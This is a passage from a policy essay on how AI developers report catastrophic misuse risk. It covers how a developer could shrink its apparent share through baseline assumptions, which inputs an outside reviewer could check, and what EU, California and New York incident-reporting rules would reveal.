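A developer that publishes one total has to defend all of it. The most serious objection to a split is that it lets the developer try to look good by making its own part small. Lawyers would probably encourage this, since it could help the company in court.

The developer could make its release look safer without lying about its model. Suppose it assumes that groups have a 0.3% chance of success without help, instead of 0.1%, and leaves every other input alone. Few readers could check that number. The total risk with the guarded release rises from 0.012 to 0.031, which makes the developer look candid about the danger. But the risk that the release adds halves, from 0.002 to 0.001, and its share of the total falls from 17% to 3%, with the rest attributed to the attackers' own skill.

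The developer could also count its earlier models as part of the background, or attribute a successful attack on its classifiers to the attacker's unusual skill, even though a better classifier might have stopped the attack.

Reporting what each party could change, instead of shares of blame, removes some of the incentive. Attackers could prevent all 0.012 catastrophes a year by not trying, but the developer would still have to report that it could prevent 0.002 by withholding the model. These figures overlap and don't have to add up to the total, so a developer can't reduce its own figure by pointing out that someone else's is larger.

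An outside reviewer with access to the company could check many of the other inputs:

- whether the classifiers run on all traffic, including contractors' conversations
- how often skilled testers get past the safeguards when they can keep trying
- whether the assumed success rate without help fits the results of control groups in uplift trials
- whether the developer's own earlier models are in the baseline
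- whether the developer used the same assumptions for its benefits as for its risks, and the same ones as in its last report

The EU's code would help with some of this. Signatories must include in the Model Report at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Internal checks are weaker. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors, though they scored the commitments in the companies' frameworks, and a company may do more than that.

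A reviewer at one company can't find out how many groups are trying to cause a catastrophe, because police and intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence. The reviewer also can't tell whether a user the company blocked went on to a rival, unless several companies pool their records of suspicious accounts or a government collects them. Estimating the total risk from all developers, or the chance that their models share a flaw, also requires information from more than one company.

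The state laws require some pooling of incident information, but it will probably reveal little about attempts. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027, and New York's new office must do so from 2028. But most of the incidents that count involve death, injury or other serious harm. Under either reporting rule, the theft of a model's weights would not count if nobody had yet been hurt, and neither would an attempt to build a weapon if a classifier blocked the attempt.

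The EU's code requires more useful incident reports. If a model's weights are stolen, a signatory must normally tell the AI Office within five days of learning about the model's involvement. Its reports on any serious incident must eventually describe the chain of events and the root cause, including any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed. They must also include any relevant patterns the company has noticed, such as in data on near misses. With enough reports, the Office could start to compare companies by how often their safeguards failed and how often attackers got past working ones.

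A government could also publish its own range for the number of attempts and the chance of success without AI, and ask every developer to use it. This is another inference, and none of these rules includes it. The range might be wrong, and intelligence agencies would probably insist on making it vague. But every developer's estimate would contain the same error, and none could make its own part look smaller by choosing a convenient number.
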